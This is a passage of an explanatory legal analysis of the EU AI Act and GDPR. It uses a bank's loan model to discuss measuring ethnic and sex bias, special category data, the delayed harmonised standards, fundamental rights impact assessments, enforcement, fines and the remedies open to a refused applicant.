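| Estimate, errors mostly in poorer districts | 40.0% | 70.7% | 30.7 points |
| Voluntary survey | 73.5% | 87.2% | 13.7 points |

In the second row, the estimated minority includes many people from the majority, so the two groups look more alike than they are. The third row shows what happens if the method mainly picks out people in poorer districts, whatever their origin, and the bank approves only 40% of them. The method then misses minority applicants in richer districts, who get loans more often, and so exaggerates the gap.

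The bank can correct for errors of the first kind if it knows how often the method is wrong. To find out, it needs data on some people's real ethnic origin. Van Bekkum makes this point about a published method whose developers said they could do without sensitive data.

Estimates may also fall under the ban. The GDPR's definition covers personal data "revealing" ethnic origin, and an estimate attached to a particular applicant is an attempt to reveal it. The Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case in 2022 that data can fall under the ban even if they reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. If the ban covers estimates, a bank needs Article 4a for them as well.

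A survey gives more reliable information about each person but depends on who answers. In the last row, refused applicants rarely reply, which hides about a third of the gap. Only about 39 people from the minority would answer, so the margin of error would be about as large as the gap. The bank could reduce the problem by asking everyone before it decides, but it would then have to convince applicants that their answers could not affect the decision.

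### Trusted third parties

An outside body such as a national statistics office may already hold data on ethnic origin. Van Bekkum regards using such a trusted third party as a possible safeguard, because the bank would not have to collect the data itself.

Condition (d) forbids other parties to receive or access the special category data. Ruohonen gives the example of a recruitment software developer that sends such data to specialist researchers abroad. This breaks the condition even though the GDPR permits some sharing. Similarly, a bank could not send its applicants' ethnic origin to the vendor of its loan model, even though the vendor might be the only one able to correct the model.

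The reverse arrangement is easier to defend. The bank sends the statistics office a list of applicants and decisions, which contains no special category data. The office matches the list to its own records and returns only four numbers, the approvals and refusals in each group, so the bank never sees anyone's ethnic origin. Both still need a legal basis for the matching, and the office has to withhold counts so small that they would identify someone. The bank would get an accurate measure of the gap in approval rates without a survey, but it could not use the result to reweight individual records.

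It is less clear whether the bank may use a cloud company or an outside auditor that works only on its instructions. The GDPR does not treat such a company as a third party, but condition (d) refers to "other parties", which the Act does not define. The safest course is to keep the data on the bank's own systems and show the auditor only the counts. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the Act fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that the guidelines would cover bias detection, include concrete examples, and could be final by the end of the year.

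### The case for and against the wider permission

The main argument for Article 4a is that an untested system can harm far more people than the test puts at risk. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that bias testing creates extra risks for the people whose data a company uses, but noted that undetected bias may affect everyone the system later assesses. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every one that might seriously harm people, which supports covering deployers and systems such as Breeze's. Van Bekkum suggests that developers might have prevented many past AI scandals if they had been able to use sensitive data to examine their datasets.

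The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also supports the case against the wider permission. Nationality is not special category data, but the benefits office's use of it shows that an organisation holding information about people's origins may misuse it. The wider permission lets many more organisations collect such information, and each new file could leak. Ruohonen cites evidence that software engineers often lack knowledge of security and privacy, and doubts that all of them could meet the Act's security requirements.

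Critics can also object that the Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Outside the high-risk category, the final text has no separate test of how serious a bias must be to justify using sensitive data, although the data protection authorities had asked for one. A company could collect data on its customers' religion, claim to be looking for bias and never correct any.

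On balance, the adopted version is easier to defend than the proposal. A company that keeps the data for marketing or never uses them to look for bias breaks both Article 4a and the GDPR, and data protection authorities can act against it, but only if they find out. That will be harder when thousands of deployers can use the permission and none has to announce that it is doing so.

Many organisations may also choose not to use it. Collecting the data is expensive, and a bank that finds a gap creates evidence that a refused applicant could use in court. Paragraph 2 creates no duty, so a deployer that does not want to know about such gaps can leave ethnic origin out of its tests.

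## Standards, impact assessments and supervision, 2025 to 2026

A bank that finds a gap between men and women in its system's results still has to decide whether the gap is too large. Article 10 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" measures against bias, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". The legislators left most of the detail to technical standards. Providers check their own systems, usually without an outside auditor, and national authorities can intervene later.

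### How a standard gets legal force

The European Commission described the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final Act.
2. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
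3. National standards bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment.
4. The members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a formal vote before the standard is published.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

Only the last step has legal effect. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the duties it covers, unless they can show otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, so a bank may use its own methods, but it must then prove that they are good enough.

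The presumption covers only the AI Act. If the bank follows a cited standard on bias and still refuses too many creditworthy women, one of them can sue under the national law that implements Directive 2004/113. Following the standard might help the bank show that it acted carefully, but it can be liable for direct discrimination even if it was careful, and it needs more than good procedures to justify indirect discrimination.

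### Providers check themselves

For every use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside examination required before launch. The bank that built the loan model would check its quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed the model as the documentation describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the model.

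A weak threshold can therefore go unnoticed. If the bank set its limit at 20 percentage points instead of five, the loan model would pass despite its 15-point gap in equal opportunity. A good standard would at least require the bank to explain why it chose that limit.

### Which standards exist in December 2026

The standards are late. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish them in 2026. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

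In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the outcome of the public enquiry was favourable. The two bodies aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

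By early December 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the four documents in this table:

| Document | Subject | Main duty | Status | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Cited in October 2026 | Yes |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft | No |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Article 10 | Draft | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating bias in two kinds of machine-learning task | None | Technical specification of 2024 | No |

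CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard in July. The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. The contents list in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), taken from the October 2025 draft, includes staff responsibilities, validation, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The clause on data management is no longer than a page. An annex describes how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

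A vendor could follow EN 18286, with a written procedure for bias tests and a person responsible for them, and still choose a poor test. The standard gives a presumption of conformity for quality management, but not for the data and bias duties in Article 10.

The standard also matters less to a bank than to a software vendor. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law is deemed to meet the duty to have a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

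Some vendors may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. The Commission found that standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it differs from the Act in its aims and its definition of "risk". Such a certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity.

### What the draft standard on bias covers

prEN 18283 should eventually tell a provider how to look for bias and what to do about it. The German standards body issued a draft edition in November 2026. The abstract in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from the algorithm, including design choices.

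For the loan model, bias in the data would include late payments that staff had recorded as defaults. Design choices could also introduce bias, for example through a training method that fits men better because they are the larger group. Even if Meding is right that Article 10 covers only data, the Commission could connect the rest of the standard to Article 9, which covers the whole system's risks.

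The abstract also includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording could be a weakness, because a bank's specification might list only bias against women, while Article 10 also covers bias against an ethnic minority if it is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The final standard should make clear that a provider cannot narrow its legal duties by leaving a group out of its specification.

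"Measures" could mean statistical measures, such as equal opportunity, or practical steps, such as correcting labels. The abstract includes no thresholds. A single maximum gap would be hard to justify, since the Court of Justice has never set one and the margin of error depends on group size.

The Commission's review criteria make the task harder. They require a standard to have reproducible tests and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also to avoid interpreting the law. A standard that allowed a gap of up to five percentage points would come close to deciding what counts as discrimination, but letting each provider pick a limit would leave a lot of room for arbitrary choices.

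One option is for the standard to require the number of approvals and refusals for each group, the margin of error, the smallest gap between groups that the test could detect, and written reasons for the threshold. Two auditors with the same data should then get the same figures, even if they disagree about whether the gap is acceptable.

Until the standard is ready, a bank can consult ISO/IEC TS 12791. This international specification covers unwanted bias in classification, such as approving or refusing a loan, and in regression, which means predicting a number, such as how much a borrower will repay. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a technical specification, not a harmonised standard. It is narrower than prEN 18283, which covers AI systems in general. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, say that the specification avoids directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate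 it properly. The bank can use it as a source of methods, but must use equality law to decide which differences matter.

### Should standards bodies decide questions of discrimination?

Davis and Schmidt accept that technical experts can update standards faster than legislators can amend a law, and that standards give companies more legal certainty. But they object that the Act leaves difficult moral and political questions to bodies that are mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, and they may never finish if they wait until everyone agrees. The resulting standard could also be too vague to help a provider or too rigid to suit both a loan model and a CV filter.

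The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy and the influence of large technology companies. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct does not let participants reveal who said what, or whom they work for, without consent. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

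The standards bodies argue that their process is already open. CEN-CENELEC says its AI committee has had the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, including small businesses, academics and NGOs, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding, and a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, also takes part, which is important for the bias standard because its members deal with discrimination cases.

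The Commission also cites a survey finding that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because "independent" could include a consultant with industry clients, which is one of the things the campaigners wanted to know about, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. But the Commission is right that AI companies have knowledge the committee needs. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude those companies, but publishing members' affiliations would not exclude anyone.

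The emergency measures also weaken the argument from the public enquiry. If a standard skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will address enquiry comments only in the next version. An equality body could point out a serious fault in the bias standard, and CEN-CENELEC could publish the standard before correcting it. The Commission could still refuse to cite the faulty version. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

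Part of the dispute has been about how much responsibility the Commission bears. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said this quotation was incomplete and accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting. The Court of Justice had held in James Elliott (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor them closely.

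When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry in September 2025, she observed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She gave the result on 25 November 2026 in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption* (2026). She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review their work properly. But she encouraged it to push them towards more transparency, and made several suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's news item *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) presented this as a request.

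The request is not binding and does not settle how far the public's right of access extends. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), the Court held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted in April 2026 that the Court did not decide whether this also applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks it does not. On its view, the public can get EN 18286 but has no equivalent right to the draft on bias or the discussions behind it.

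Standards bodies can competently decide how to calculate a margin of error or document a test, but they are poorly placed to decide how many creditworthy women a bank may wrongly refuse. If CEN-CENELEC puts such a limit in the standard, there is a very strong case for publishing who proposed it and why.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Standards mainly concern the provider. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Some descriptions of the article mention only public bodies, but it also covers private lenders and insurers. The duty applies to:

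- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as healthcare or social housing, for any use in Annex III except critical infrastructure;
- deployers that use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score;
- deployers that use AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

A private bank must therefore assess its loan model, and a welfare office must assess its fraud model. A city council must assess a CV filter, but a private employer using the same filter does not have to unless the employer provides public services. This gap is notable because EU equality law protects people on more grounds at work than when they apply for a loan.

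On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the six elements in Article 27(1), and a separate notice explains who must do the assessment and when. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the template. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The final template will be compulsory and available as an online tool. The duty to do the assessment applies from December 2027.

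### An assessment of the loan model

For the bank's loan model, short answers on the six elements might look like this:

| Article 27(1) | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| (a) How the bank will use the system | The model scores each application, and a loan officer reviews the score before the bank decides |
| (b) Period and frequency | Every consumer loan application from January 2028, for about three years |
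| (c) People affected | All applicants, especially women, part-time workers and people returning from a career break |
| (d) Specific risks | In tests, the model refused 25% of the women who would have repaid, and 10% of such men |
| (e) Human oversight | Loan officers see the score, the cutoff and the main reasons; an analyst compares results for men and women every month |
| (f) What happens if the risk occurs | The head of lending suspends the model, staff review the refusals again, and applicants can complain to a named office |

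The entry under (d) shows that the risk has already occurred in testing. A bank that also built the model should correct it before launch under Article 9. A bank that bought it would depend on the figures in the vendor's instructions. If those contain no results for women, the bank should ask the vendor for them or test the model on its own past applicants.

The bank still has to judge how serious the risk is. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for this published by the Commission's research department. The method is ethics advice for EU-funded researchers and has no official status under Article 27. It rates the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to repair. The ratings are not averaged, so good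 data security cannot make up for discrimination.

The likelihood for the loan model is high because the tests found the gap. The severity depends on the loan. A woman refused credit for a sofa can probably wait or try elsewhere, while one refused a mortgage may lose the house. The harm would also be more severe if most other banks used the same vendor's model, because they might refuse her too.

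A bank normally already has a data protection impact assessment, and Article 27 lets it build on that. But according to Rijo, the research department's note found that data protection assessments cover other rights only to a limited extent. A bank that copied its old assessment into the new template would probably miss the gap between men and women.

The bank must send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the bank must abandon the model and does not require it to consult applicants. Public authorities generally have to put a summary of their findings in the EU database, but private banks do not.

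The assessment is more useful for risks that come from how an organisation uses a system. A welfare office that planned to search only poor neighbourhoods, as SyRI's users did, would have to describe that plan under (a) and the people it affects under (c). An authority could then question the plan before the searches had gone on for years.

### Inspections, equality bodies and fines

Market surveillance authorities enforce the duties on high-risk systems. For a bank's loan model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, although a member state can choose another. The authority has full access to the technical documentation and the training, validation and testing data. It can also demand the source code if documents and tests are not enough.

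An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct the model or withdraw it. Under Article 82, it can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so the bank can still face action even if it follows a cited standard.

Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of them. A loan model that unlawfully discriminates against women could count as such an incident. But a bank might argue that it has found only a statistical gap, and that only a court can settle whether the gap is unlawful.

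Equality bodies matter here because financial supervisors know more about credit risk than about discrimination. Since the Omnibus, equality bodies' requests for documents under Article 77 go through the market surveillance authority. This gives companies a single point of contact, but equality bodies now depend on that authority to handle their requests quickly.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether a breach occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the loan model, testers could compare the scores of paired artificial applications that differ only in a career break, which would be very difficult for a refused applicant to do herself.

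Equality bodies also have powers outside the AI Act. Directive (EU) 2024/1499, which member states had to implement by June 2026, requires that equality bodies be able to investigate possible discrimination and take part in court proceedings. It covers discrimination based on ethnic origin and, for services such as loans, sex. An equality body with enough staff could therefore investigate the bank's results for men and women.

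Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching Article 10, while a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €300,000. Member states decide whether public authorities can be fined, so in some countries a welfare office might face only an order to change its model.

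The 2024 list of duties covered by the second row includes deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not their duties under Article 27 on impact assessments or Article 86 on explanations. If a bank breaches either of those two articles, the penalty depends on national law.

### What a refused applicant can obtain

A woman who has been refused a bank loan can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. She needs only grounds to consider that someone has broken the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not give her a right to a decision on her own case. A complaint to the data protection authority gives her stronger rights, because the GDPR requires that authority to inform her of the complaint's progress or outcome within three months, and she can go to court if it does not.

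| What she wants | What she can get |
|---|---|
| Reasons for her own refusal | An explanation, usually under the GDPR or consumer credit law |
| Approval rates for men and women | No general right, though a court may hold the bank's silence against it |
| The bank's test reports and impact assessment | No right under the Act; authorities can see them |
| An investigation of the model | She can ask for one but cannot insist on it |
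| Compensation | Only through a claim under other law, such as equality law |
| The loan itself | No right under the Act |

Any fine goes to the state, though an official finding that the bank failed to test for bias could help her as evidence in a discrimination claim. But the authority may take years, and national time limits for her claim may run out first.

A refused loan applicant's best chance is often to take the explanation of the refusal to an equality body, which can seek the figures she cannot get. A consumer organisation may also be able to help, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that such organisations can enforce through representative actions. It could ask a court to stop the bank's breach on behalf of many borrowers. This route is open to loan applicants because they are consumers, but generally not to people rejected by a CV filter.
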